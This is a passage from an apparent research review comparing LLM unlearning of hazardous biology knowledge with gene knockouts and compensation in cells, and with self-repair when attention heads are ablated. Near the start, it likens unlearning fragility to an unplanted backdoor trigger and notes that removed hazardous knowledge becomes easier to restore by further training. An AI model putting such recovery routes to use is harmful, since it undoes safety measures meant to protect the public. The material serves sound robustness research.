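An unlearned model may answer questions on a retained subject well but fail when a particular word appears in them. Thaker and colleagues took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that occurs often in the forget set for hazardous biology. An obviously irrelevant option should make a question easier, and the original model's accuracy generally rose. With the same change, the accuracy of the model unlearned with RMU fell close to chance.

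Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with nine methods in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, and all nine made the model vulnerable. The table shows four of them. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the model to prefer answers such as "I don't know". The last column shows the effect of the paper's proposed remedy.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU with the inserted word | The same, with the remedy |
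|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.4% | 59.8% | |
| RMU | 56.8% | 47.3% | 52.3% |
| Adaptive RMU | 56.7% | 43.3% | 56.6% |
| NPO | 55.8% | 29.4% | 48.0% |
| DPO | 53.5% | 24.9% | 56.0% |

RMU's two loss terms may explain why this happens. The Wikipedia text in the retain set dates from 2016, four years before SARS-CoV-2 was named, so the name appears only in the forget set. Gradient descent can therefore lower the forget term without raising the retain term by scrambling activations wherever the name appears, whatever the rest of the text is about. Attention layers can then carry the disturbance to the position where the model answers.

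Dang and colleagues compare this to a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a trigger appears, though nobody planted this one on purpose. They also found that RMU models became more fragile when training pushed the activations further. Their remedy adds small random noise to the activations or predictions that the model must reproduce for the retain set, which makes the model less sensitive to small disturbances. Accuracy on hazardous questions stays low, but the removed knowledge becomes easier to restore by further training.

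Mixed prompts cause a similar problem. Thaker and colleagues used TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, and asked about a forgotten author and a retained one in the same prompt. A model trained to say "I don't know" refused both questions. ECO, which uses a classifier to detect forbidden prompts, did not block either question, and the model answered both correctly. A model retrained without the forgotten author made up an answer about that author and answered the other question correctly, which is the behavior unlearning is supposed to imitate. A model trained with gradient ascent was more stable on paired questions, but its answers about retained authors were worse even without the pairing.

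Biologists test yeast knockouts in many environments because some defects appear only in a few. Unlearned models need similar tests, using unrelated questions that contain words from the forget set.

### Knowledge that depends on other knowledge

Removing one subject may also weaken another that builds on it. *The WMDP Benchmark* removed three fields covered by MMLU from Zephyr, one at a time, and each time tested a related subject that was meant to be kept.

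| Field removed | Accuracy on that field | Related subject | Accuracy on the related subject | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 56.7 → 22.9 | Jurisprudence | 71.3 → 32.4 | 58.6 → 50.8 |
| Economics | 60.2 → 29.0 | Econometrics | 45.6 → 36.8 | 58.6 → 56.1 |
| Physics | 38.8 → 22.2 | Mathematics | 34.6 → 33.5 | 58.6 → 56.6 |

Jurisprudence is the theory of law and makes little sense without it. Econometrics applies statistics to economic questions, so it needs some economics, while mathematics doesn't need physics at all. The losses follow this order of dependence. Zephyr started only ten points above guessing in mathematics, so it had less to lose there, but the order is the same when each loss is measured as a share of the model's original lead over guessing. That lead fell by 84% in jurisprudence, 43% in econometrics and 11% in mathematics.

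This suggests that jurisprudence depends on legal knowledge, but the two subjects also overlap, so the model may use the same weights for both. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could put the missing legal facts in the prompt. If performance on jurisprudence then recovered, the loss would have come from dependence on those facts. The test would be hard to interpret after RMU, because the legal terms in the prompt might themselves disrupt the answer.

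Removing a concept can harm a model's knowledge of other subjects more than its knowledge of related ones. In one experiment in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025), removing hazardous biology from a Llama-3 model lowered its MMLU biology score by 0.9 points and its overall MMLU score by 5.7. Shin, Tapia and colleagues (2026), in *ROKA*, also found uneven losses in an image classifier. Unlearning one class cut accuracy on another by almost 60%, while accuracy on some classes held steady or improved.

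### Whether gentler methods remove less

Some methods leave most abilities almost unchanged. Dang and colleagues gave the RMU model eight general tests of areas such as common sense, science and truthfulness, and no score fell by more than 0.8 points. Its accuracy on hazardous questions dropped from 54% to 28%, so weak removal doesn't explain the stable general scores, at least by this measure.

In *PREUNLEARN*, by contrast, the gentler methods, NPO and UNDIAL, clearly removed less. They raised perplexity on the forget sets by only 5% to 65%, while gradient ascent raised it about fivefold on Llama and 13-fold on Qwen. Their smaller side effects therefore don't show that they would do less damage if they removed as much as gradient ascent.

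A method that removes less of the target knowledge can also do more damage to other knowledge. On Zephyr, LLMU lowered accuracy by only 6 points on hazardous biology and by 13 on MMLU, whereas the first version of RMU lowered it by 36 and 1.5 points. The choice of forget set matters too. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* applied one method to a Mistral model with three forget sets, each written by a different language model.

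| Author of the forget set | Hazardous biology | MMLU biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 67.5% | 72.9% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3 | 49.4% | 70.8% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 31.8% | 56.7% | 47.7% |
| Mistral itself | 27.2% | 66.7% | 57.8% |

The forget set that did the least damage also removed the least target knowledge. But the set that removed the most lowered the MMLU score by less than two points, while GPT-4o mini's set removed slightly less and lowered it by twelve.

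The fairest way to compare methods is to stop each one at the same level of forgetting. Ko and colleagues came close to this by training with each of three methods until a classifier found no harmful answers to the prompts in the forget set. All three methods substantially damaged answers to harmless questions near the removed material, though to different degrees. The original model averaged 7.3 out of 10 on these questions, compared with 3.7 after NPO with a retain term, 3.5 after LLMU, and 2.3 after gradient ascent with a retain term.

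*The WMDP Benchmark* tested whether hazardous knowledge remained inside the unlearned models by training simple classifiers to read the correct answers from the activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, so it is unlikely that the models work out the answers and withhold them. But the unlearning method distorts the activations whenever the hazardous subject comes up, so the weights could still contain knowledge that doesn't show up in the activations. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) reviewed three families of unlearning methods and found that those that change only selected weights are more stable and precise. They conclude that none of the three is equivalent to retraining the model without the data it was meant to forget.

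## How cells cope with a lost gene

Removing a gene can damage other traits, but it can also have no apparent effect. Cells cope with the loss in three ways, on different timescales. In standing redundancy, another gene or pathway already does the same job. In active compensation, the cell makes related genes more active within hours, without any new mutation. In compensatory evolution, cells with new mutations that offset the harm outgrow the rest over many generations. Any of these could produce a healthy-looking mutant, and each needs a different experiment to detect it.

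### Genes that yeast can do without

The makers of the yeast deletion collection did not know in advance which deletions would kill the cell, so they started with cells that had two copies of every gene. They deleted one copy of a gene and let the cells form spores, each of which inherits only one of the two copies. If the spores without the gene could not grow, the gene was essential. According to *A comprehensive overview of yeast libraries*, they used this test to identify the 1,105 essential genes that the pleiotropy counts leave out, a little under a fifth of all yeast genes.

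That figure applies to a rich medium containing glucose. *From beer to breadboards*, a review of yeast research, reports that different genes are essential under different conditions, and that every "nonessential" gene had a measurable effect on fitness when deleted. "Nonessential" therefore means only that the cell can survive without the gene in a particular medium.

*Role of Duplicate Genes in Robustness against Deleterious Human Mutations* distinguishes two sources of redundancy, alternative pathways (such as two chemical routes to the same product) and duplicate genes, or paralogs, whose functions still partly overlap. In yeast and nematode worms, losing a gene that has a duplicate usually does less harm than losing one without. The evidence from mice is less clear. *Effect of Duplicate Genes on Mouse Genetic Robustness* describes two studies in which essential genes were about as common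 among duplicated genes as among single ones. One possible reason is that duplicated mouse genes tend to make proteins with more interaction partners, so they may have been more important to begin with.

A paralog can take over a lost gene's function without becoming more active. Two related proteins may be able to bind the same partners, but in a normal cell the one that binds more strongly or is more abundant blocks the other from binding. Deleting that protein's gene frees the partners, so the other protein can bind them. *Paralog dependency indirectly affects the robustness of human cells* describes evidence for this mechanism in yeast and mammalian cells.

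### Deleting two genes at once

To reveal redundancy, geneticists delete genes in pairs. If a cell survives either deletion alone but dies from both together, the pair is synthetic lethal. Less extreme cases need a number, and *A strategy for extracting and analyzing large-scale quantitative epistatic interaction data* gives the usual formula:

ε = W_ab − W_a W_b

W_a and W_b are the fitnesses of the two single mutants, W_ab is the fitness of the double mutant, and a normal cell has a fitness of 1. If the genes act independently, their effects should multiply, which makes ε about zero. Suppose one deletion lowers fitness to 0.95 and the other lowers it to 0.98. The expected fitness of the double mutant is 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.93. If its actual fitness is 0.20, then ε ≈ 0.20 − 0.93 = −0.73, which suggests that each single deletion did little harm only because the other gene was still present.

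ε can also be positive. If two genes serve the same pathway and deleting either one stops it, each single mutant might grow at 0.6. The expected value for the double mutant is 0.36, but it may also grow at 0.6, because the second deletion breaks a pathway that has already stopped. In that case ε is 0.24.

In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) measured such interactions across most of the yeast genome. They used robots to cross mutant strains, making about 23 million double mutants, and measured the fitness of each by the size of its colony. Yeast can't grow without an essential gene, so for those genes they used mutations that weaken the protein at a chosen temperature instead of removing it. They found about 550,000 negative interactions, in about 2% of the combinations, and about 350,000 positive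 ones. The negative interactions tended to connect genes with related functions. Essential genes had five times as many interactions as nonessential ones.

Researchers could make the same comparison with two components of a neural network. They would first have to decide how much damage to expect if the components were independent, because losses in test accuracy don't necessarily multiply as growth rates do.

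### A knockout that did less harm than a knockdown

The zebrafish gene *egfl7* makes a protein found around the cells that line blood vessels. In earlier experiments, embryos developed severe blood vessel defects when researchers knocked the gene down with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that binds to a particular messenger RNA and blocks its translation. In *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015) instead knocked the gene out by deleting four letters of DNA, which created a premature stop signal. Fewer than 5% of the mutants had brain hemorrhages. The mutants otherwise had normal-looking blood vessels and grew into fertile adults.

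The simplest explanation was that the morpholino was toxic. Morpholinos can affect the wrong genes, and high doses often activate *p53*, a gene that responds to stress and damage. Rossi and colleagues found that one nanogram of the *egfl7* morpholino reduced the protein by about 80% without activating *p53*, but two nanograms activated it.

They then injected one nanogram of the morpholino into the offspring of parents that each had one mutated copy of *egfl7*. A quarter of these embryos should be full mutants, with two mutated copies. As in the *Azi1* control, if the morpholino did its harm by means other than blocking the gene, it should harm full mutants as often as their siblings. Only three of the 32 embryos with defective vessels were full mutants, compared with the eight expected by chance. At half the dose, only one of 42 embryos with defective vessels was a full mutant, as were eight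 of the ten normal-looking embryos examined. The morpholino therefore did its damage mainly by blocking *egfl7*. Knocking the gene down with CRISPR interference caused similar defects, but a control version aimed at the other DNA strand did not.

To find out what protected the mutants, Rossi and colleagues compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos. Only Emilin3a, which shares an important region with the Egfl7 protein, differed significantly. It was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. The genes for Emilin3a and two of its relatives were also more active in mutants, but not in embryos with either kind of knockdown. When the researchers injected RNA for Emilin2 or Emilin3 along with the morpholino, a significant share of the embryos escaped the circulatory defects. This is good evidence that emilins are at least part of the reason the mutants were healthy.

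These tests rule out toxicity for one reagent at one dose. A 2018 study, *Genetic compensation triggered by actin mutation prevents the muscle damage*, found a similar response to mutation but not to knockdown in the zebrafish muscle gene *actc1b*. But *Knockout, Knockdown, and the Schrödinger Paradox* notes that differences between zebrafish mutants and knockdowns often come from toxic or off-target effects, especially with morpholinos, so researchers have to repeat the control for each gene.

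### What triggers the response

Some compensation starts because a protein is missing. In mice, the protein RPL22 normally inhibits its paralog *Rpl22l1*, so losing RPL22 makes the paralog more active. El-Brolosy and Stainier point out that a knockdown should also trigger this feedback, because it reduces the protein. The emilin genes responded only to mutation, so their response needed another explanation.

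El-Brolosy, Kontarakis and colleagues (2019), in *Genetic compensation triggered by mutant mRNA degradation*, traced the trigger to the breakdown of the mutated gene's messenger RNA. They studied several genes in zebrafish and mouse cells, and several experiments pointed the same way:

- Giving mutants working RNA for the missing protein did not stop the response, so the lack of protein was not the cause.
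- Two mutations that created premature stop signals but left the messenger RNA stable produced no response. Damage to the DNA was therefore not enough.
- Disabling *upf1*, a gene that cells need to destroy faulty messenger RNA, abolished the response.
- Normal zebrafish embryos responded when the researchers injected RNA that cells quickly break down. The related genes were already more active six hours after fertilization.
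- Deleting a whole gene, or the promoter where its transcription starts, left no messenger RNA to break down. In most of these mutants the related genes did not become more active.

The last result means two complete knockouts of the same gene can have different effects. Zebrafish missing the whole *egfl7* gene had pronounced vascular defects, unlike those with the four-letter deletion. Emilin genes still became more active in the fish missing the whole gene, but less so than in those with the four-letter deletion. Similarly, fish without the promoter of *alcama* had an elongated heart chamber, while fish with a small deletion in the same gene did not.

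In mouse cells, at least half of the genes with sequences similar to the mutated gene's messenger RNA became more active, compared with at most 21% of other genes. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2019) also linked compensation to messenger RNA with a premature stop signal in *PTC-bearing mRNA elicits a genetic compensation response via Upf3a and COMPASS components*. COMPASS is a group of proteins that adds activating marks to the proteins DNA wraps around.

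Cells break down messenger RNA in the cytoplasm, but the genes that respond are in the nucleus. El-Brolosy, Oak and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms linking cytoplasmic decay of translation-defective mRNA to transcriptional adaptation*, looked for something that could connect the two. They used mouse cells in which the decay of mutant *Actg1* messenger RNA made its paralog *Actg2* more active. They added a working copy of *Actg1* so that a shortage of its protein wouldn't confound the result. Then they disabled other genes across the genome and measured *Actg2* activity.

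ILF3, a protein that moves between the cytoplasm and the nucleus, had the strongest effect of the RNA-binding proteins. Without it, *Actg2* activity fell in the mutant cells but not in normal ones. The mutant RNA broke down as before, so ILF3 must act after the breakdown. Artificially attaching ILF3 to RNA at the *Actg2* gene in normal cells made the gene more active.

The researchers also searched for the part of the *Actg1* RNA that directs the response toward *Actg2*. They divided the RNA into overlapping 237-letter pieces, each shifted one letter from the last, and tested them all. The active pieces shared a 75-letter stretch that closely resembles part of *Actg2*. This stretch activated *Actg2* by itself, but it stopped working when they changed a few letters in the region that best matched *Actg2*.

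El-Brolosy and colleagues propose that ILF3 binds such fragments and enters the nucleus with them. In this working model, the fragments then pair with antisense RNA, which cells copy from the opposite DNA strand of the related gene, and ILF3 brings in proteins that increase transcription. The researchers do not yet know the size or structure of the natural fragments, and some candidate fragments had no effect when put into cells. ILF3 also seems to matter for genes other than *Actg1*. The team disrupted 84 genes in a human cell line and found 754 cases in which another gene showed signs of this response. Most of these responding genes became less active without ILF3.

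Ablating part of a neural network leaves nothing like these RNA fragments. Later layers can react only to the change in their input, so any self-repair is more like the feedback between RPL22 and its paralog.

### How often paralogs respond

Mellis, Melzer and colleagues (2024), in *Prevalence of and gene regulatory constraints on transcriptional adaptation in single cells*, looked for compensation in published data from mouse and human knockouts. For 16 of 74 genes, more paralogs became active than expected by chance. The true share may be higher, because their test detected only one of three genes already known to trigger the response. But some of the 16 could reflect feedback from the protein's absence, because a rise in a paralog's messenger RNA does not show what triggered it.

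Yeast seems to compensate differently. DeLuna, Springer and colleagues (2010), in *Need-Based Up-Regulation of Protein Levels in Response to Deletion*, found that paralogs became more abundant only in growth conditions where the cell needed their function. Mellis and colleagues cite studies suggesting that yeast lacks the response to premature stop signals.

A paralog can also become scarcer. Venkatesh, Quinn and colleagues (2025), in *Proteomic compensation by paralogs preserves protein interaction networks after gene loss*, call this collateral loss, and call a rise in the paralog's protein "proteomic compensation". They first measured proteins in human cells with one of 34 genes knocked out, and confirmed the loss of the targeted protein for 23 of those genes. For a broader sample, they studied 930 tumors, many of which had lost one of their two copies of a gene. The table uses Venkatesh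 and colleagues' count for the yeast result.

| Material | Tested | Paralog rises | Paralog falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeast deletions (DeLuna and colleagues) | 202 pairs | Just over 10% | |
| Mouse and human knockouts (Mellis and colleagues) | 74 genes | 16 (22%) | |
| Human cells with selected knockouts (Venkatesh and colleagues) | 46 pairs | 14 (30%) | 3 (7%) |
| Human tumors missing one copy (Venkatesh and colleagues) | 5,128 pairs | 603 (12%) | 532 (10%) |

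The 30% is probably too high for genes in general, because Venkatesh and colleagues chose many of the knockouts for known or suspected synthetic lethality, which they expected to accompany compensation. The tumor figures cover far more genes, but they are correlations, and most of the tumors still had a working copy of the gene. The yeast figure of about 10% is still unlikely to be background noise, because in *The proteomic landscape of genome-wide genetic perturbations*, which used a different method, a given yeast protein increased in only about 0.5% of all knockouts.

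Collateral loss, in which losing one paralog also reduces the protein made by the other, often makes sense when the two proteins work as a unit. GMPPA and GMPPB form a complex, and tumors that had lost a copy of *GMPPB* also had less GMPPA, perhaps because GMPPA is less stable without GMPPB. A researcher who attributed all the effects of such a loss to *GMPPB* would overlook the drop in GMPPA.

Compensation was more common between synthetic lethal pairs, so an increase in a paralog may mean that the cell now depends on it. Mellis and colleagues note cases in which a paralog became more active but the defect remained, so the increase does not guarantee a healthy cell. Compensation can also depend on the cell's stage of development. In *Fine-Tuning Amyloid Precursor Protein Expression through Nonsense-Mediated mRNA Decay*, human nerve cells compensated for a mutation early in their development,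 but the researchers could not detect it later.

### Mutations that offset the loss

Over generations, a knockout strain can acquire other mutations, sometimes before anyone has studied it. These mutations change the rest of the genome, which redundancy and active compensation do not. The Saccharomyces Genome Database's *Gene Knockouts May Not Be So Clean After All* (2013) describes how Teng and coworkers tested 250 strains from the yeast deletion collection. They grew six colonies from each strain and gradually raised the temperature. In 105 strains, at least one colony consistently behaved differently from the others, whereas 26 samples of normal yeast showed no such variation. Some effects that biologists attribute to a missing gene may therefore come from a later mutation.

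Szamecz, Boross and colleagues (2014), in *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution*, observed compensation directly in yeast. They chose 187 gene deletions that slowed growth by at least 10% and started four populations from each. For 104 days, or about 400 generations, they moved a small sample of each population to fresh medium every two days. They did the same with 22 populations of normal yeast as controls, because any yeast may adapt to the laboratory.

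The normal populations became 5% fitter on average, and the deletion strains 23% fitter. For 68% of the deletions, at least one of the four populations improved disproportionately compared with the normal yeast. Many came close to normal growth. The slowest-growing strains were the most likely to recover, possibly because a badly impaired cell can benefit from many kinds of mutation, including some with harmful side effects.

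The researchers sequenced 41 of the evolved populations and found an average of six single-letter mutations in each. Two populations that started from the same deletion shared only about 5% of their mutated genes, so there were usually many ways to recover. But if the deleted gene made part of a protein complex, mutations affected another part of the same complex ten times more often than expected by chance.

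Paralogs played little part in recovery. Deletion strains with a paralog were no more likely to recover than those without one, and the researchers found only one clear case of recovery through extra copies of a paralog. After losing *RPL6B*, three populations duplicated a stretch of chromosome that contains its paralog *RPL6A*. Adding copies of *RPL6A* to the original deletion strain also improved its growth. Other populations recovered through mutations that disabled a second gene. For example, one that lacked *RPB9* acquired a premature stop signal in *WHI2*, and deliberately deleting *WHI2* partly reversed the harm from losing *RPB9*.

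Cells that evolved faster growth usually did not return to their original state. Szamecz and colleagues measured gene activity in eight of the deletion strains before and after evolution. Typically, only 10–30% of the genes disturbed by the deletion had moved significantly back towards normal activity. Selection favored any mutation that increased growth, whether or not it restored the lost function. For the same reason, a model that recovers its general test scores after more training has not necessarily regained an erased concept, so developers need to test general performance and the erased concept separately.

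Recovery also depended on the environment. Szamecz and colleagues tested 237 evolved populations in 14 environments with different nutrients and stresses. Compared with their unevolved ancestors, the populations grew better in 52% of cases and worse in 8%, with no clear difference in the rest. Populations with the same deletion grew similarly in the medium where they had evolved but differed more in other environments.

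One of the deleted genes, *MDM34*, helps move fatty molecules into mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy from food. When the researchers put it back into four evolved populations, the accumulated mutations were harmful in three of them. One such mutation, in *MGA2*, compensated for the missing gene only in media that were not acidic. But some strains that had lost *RPL6B* or *ATP11* grew about 25% faster than normal yeast in salty medium, although their ancestors had grown more slowly than normal in every medium.

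*Genetic interaction network has a very limited impact on the evolutionary trajectories* found that lost genes steered evolution less strongly in a detailed study of yeast without *COG7* or *NUP133*. Both genes interact with many others, so the researchers expected the populations to benefit fairly often from losing another gene, but the known interactions had little influence on how the populations evolved. Two deletions are too few to overturn a result from 187, but this finding makes it harder to predict which mutations will compensate for a particular loss.

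Compensation can change which other genes a cell can tolerate losing. In *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network*, Kingma, Glazenburg and colleagues (2026) studied yeast in which further gene deletions had compensated for a defect in cell polarity, the process that gives a cell a front and a back. They disrupted genes throughout the genome and found that the strain's tolerance to disruption had changed for many genes, including some with no clear connection to polarity.

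## Self-repair when part of a language model is ablated

Language models can also compensate for a missing part within a single forward pass. When a researcher ablates an attention head, later layers produce different outputs, and the model's answer often changes less than the head's own contribution would suggest. A developer who wants to remove a concept and tests parts by ablating them one at a time can therefore miss those that would take over.

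### Direct and total effects

An attention head can help produce the right answer by raising the right token's score directly or by adding something to the residual stream that later layers use. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) separates the two with terms from causal inference. A head's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the token's score while all other outputs stay the same. Its total effect, which an ordinary ablation measures, is the amount the score changes when the head is removed and later layers can react.

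Researchers can calculate the direct effect without ablating anything. The final stream is a sum, so they take the head's term alone and multiply it by the stored vector for the correct token. A normalization layer divides the stream by a number proportional to the stream's length before the model compares it with the stored token vectors, and the calculation keeps that number fixed.

If nothing after the head depended on it, ablating the head would lower the score by exactly its direct effect. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair as the departure from this:

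self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's score, and ablating it lowers the score by 0.6. Self-repair is then −0.6 − (−1.0) = 0.4. If the score had fallen by 1.3, self-repair would be −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call a negative result downstream breakage, because later parts of the model relied on the head's output and do worse without it. The measure gives only the net effect, so 0.4 could also be 0.6 of repair minus 0.2 of breakage.

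### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The first known case comes from GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it picks the right name at the end of a sentence. In their example, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to supply "Mary". They traced this behavior to a circuit, a set of 26 heads that together produce it. Three of these, the name mover heads, attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy the name to the output. The researchers measured performance by subtracting the model's score for "John" from its score for "Mary", a margin that averaged 3.56.

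They then ablated all three name movers, replacing their outputs with averages from sentences that contained three unrelated names. This kept grammatical information but removed the answer. The margin fell by only 5%, because other heads had begun to copy the name. Wang and colleagues picked out the eight with the largest direct effects and called them backup name mover heads. In the intact model, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and the other two favored the subject, "John".

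Compensation does not require dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout produced the backups in GPT-2, and it may have contributed there.

McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers while the model completed 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the model's preferred answer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the preferred answer's score, but do so less after an ablation. Together, the two effects restored about 70% of the lost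 score at the middle layers.

Both experiments used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single heads on ordinary text in several families of models, using up to a million tokens per model. Each head matters for only a few tokens, so they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers, but it was usually partial, and on average the score still fell.

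Self-repair varied widely around these averages. When a single head was ablated, the rest of the model made up for almost none of the loss on some tokens and more than all of it on others, so the right answer's score sometimes rose. Some heads had large direct effects that barely correlated with the damage from ablating them. Self-repair therefore doesn't follow a simple rule, such as a fixed rate of 70% for all late heads.

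### Where the repair comes from

Some of the repair comes from the final normalization layer, which can't copy names or recall facts. Components that favor the same token tend to push the stream in similar directions, so removing one usually makes the stream shorter. The layer then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, and no other part reacts, then

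change in the score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 15, the head's direct effect is 1.0 and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 1.0 = −0.72 instead of −1.0, so the 2% change in scale offsets 0.28 of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda confirmed this with heads in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model. Its attention and MLP parts run in parallel within each layer, so only normalization comes after a last-layer head. For one such head, S/S′ was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from other text, and on all of them when they set the output to zero. Across many layers and models, rescaling made up about 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat this as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap each token's value between 0% and 100%. Elsewhere they describe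 the figure as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

Another part of the repair comes from components that normally offset some of the ablated head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3 and the formula counts the other 0.7 as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

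They found that a few neurons often account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, the strongest of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect on more than 40% of the selected tokens. The neurons responsible vary with the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair. Many other neurons also changed a little, and their changes partly cancelled out.

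Some attention heads work in a similar way. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) studied a head in GPT-2 small that lowers the score of a token if earlier layers predict it and it has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers may predict "love" again, and suppressing it makes "war" more likely. In the sentence about Mary and John, the name movers raise the score for "Mary", and two suppression heads lower it somewhat. When the name movers are ablated, the suppression heads have less to suppress, so they lower the score less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to these two heads.

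The backup heads raise the score of any name they attend to. They attend less to a name when the name movers have copied it, and more when the name movers are ablated. McDougall and colleagues looked for the signal that causes this change. They removed the part of the name movers' output that directly represents the predicted name, but this made little difference to most backup heads, so the signal must be elsewhere in that output.

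Rushing and Nanda suggest a more general explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. In this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a rough estimate of the answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Several heads may be able to do the same task, and the first one to do it also leaves a signal that the task is done. If that head is ablated, the signal is missing and a later head does the task instead. As evidence, they point to a head in GPT-2 medium whose direct effect shrank when they added its own output to its input. They also saw backup heads copying names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, so these heads do more than compensate for ablation. However, in informal observations, heads that look back one token or continue a repeated sequence did not seem to have backups.

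Later layers also correct earlier ones when nothing has been ablated. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what each pair of layers adds to the residual stream, averaged over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, neighboring layers, but not more distant ones, partly reversed each other's contributions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. This pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger over time. Changing the size of one layer's contribution changed the next layer's correction roughly in proportion.

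A layer that reverses part of its neighbor's output should reverse less when a researcher ablates the neighbor, and the formula would count the difference as self-repair. Some of the self-repair measured in these models may therefore be just a reduction in ordinary correction. But this can't explain the backup heads in GPT-2, which is one of the two model families where Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern.

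### A double-knockout screen for attention heads

Ablating heads one at a time underestimates both a name mover and its backups. The name mover seems unimportant because the backups replace it, and the backups seem unimportant because the name mover is still working. Yeast geneticists solve the same problem by deleting genes in pairs, which reveals synthetic lethality. Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, do something similar with attention heads, in a method they call CoAx:

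1. Ablate each candidate head alone and record how the scores of all possible next tokens change.
2. Ablate the known main heads together. In GPT-2 small these are the three name movers, which leaves 141 candidates.
3. With the main heads still missing, ablate each candidate again and record the further change.
4. Rank the candidates by how much their effect has grown.

To turn each set of changes into one number, they use

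E = Σ pᵢ (vᵢ − v̄)²

averaged over the prompts. Here vᵢ is the change in the score of token i, pᵢ is the intact model's probability for that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves E at zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Suppose there are two tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. If ablating a head alone changes their scores by 0.2 and 0, E is 0.01. If the changes are 2 and 0 once the name movers are missing, E is 1, so the head's effect has grown by 0.99.

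In form, this is a double-knockout screen. The yeast formula multiplies the effects of single deletions, but scores in a language model are sums, so the natural expectation for two independent parts is a sum:

interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing the name movers − effect of removing the head

The first two terms together give the head's effect when the name movers are missing, and subtracting the third gives the growth in that effect. Two differences from the yeast screen affect what the ranking means. Gong and colleagues test every head against one fixed group, while the yeast researchers crossed mutants across most of the genome. E also squares the changes, so it doesn't show whether a head has begun to help or to do harm.

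Ablating the three name movers removed their direct effect of 2.52, but the margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The backups' combined direct effect rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. That of the other 133 heads, including the two suppression heads, rose from −0.77 to 0.39, a gain of 1.16. The named backups therefore supplied only about half of the compensation from attention heads. Ablating the name movers and their backups together did 1.9 times the total damage of ablating them separately.

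Gong and colleagues tested the ranking against the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head that isn't a backup, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table compares full ablation with AtP\* GradDrop, a gradient-based estimate designed to correct for self-repair.

| How importance is measured | In the intact model | Without the name movers | Growth between the two |
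|---|---|---|---|
| Full ablation | 0.603 | 0.758 | 0.941 (CoAx) |
| AtP\* GradDrop | 0.665 | 0.779 | 0.938 |

The best attribution method applied to the intact model therefore scored 0.665, against 0.941 for CoAx. But AtP\* GradDrop did almost as well as CoAx when it also measured growth, so the improvement comes mainly from comparing the intact and ablated models. A much simpler method, ranking heads by how closely their activity follows that of the name movers, reached 0.93 without ablating anything. All the backups are in the last three layers, though, and among heads in those layers the simpler method scored 0.78 and CoAx 0.91.

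CoAx also needs the right starting group of heads. When Gong and colleagues started with random heads whose removal did similar damage, instead of the name movers, the ROC-AUC fell to 0.43. Even with the name movers, CoAx ranked only four of the eight backups among its top eight candidates and six among its top 20.

The evaluation also risked being circular, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backup heads by what they did after the name movers were ablated. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list of five heads, based only on how heads behave in the intact model. CoAx scored 0.983 on that list.

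To test whether the heads CoAx selected do the repairing, they ablated the name movers and held the top eight candidates at their normal outputs, so that these heads could not react. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, although the random result varied widely. They also ablated the top eight along with the name movers, and compared the resulting margin with the margin after ablating the name movers and the known backups. The two margins differed by 0.99, compared with 1.24 when random heads were used in place of the top eight. By this measure, CoAx was only somewhat better than chance at finding heads with the same role as the backups.

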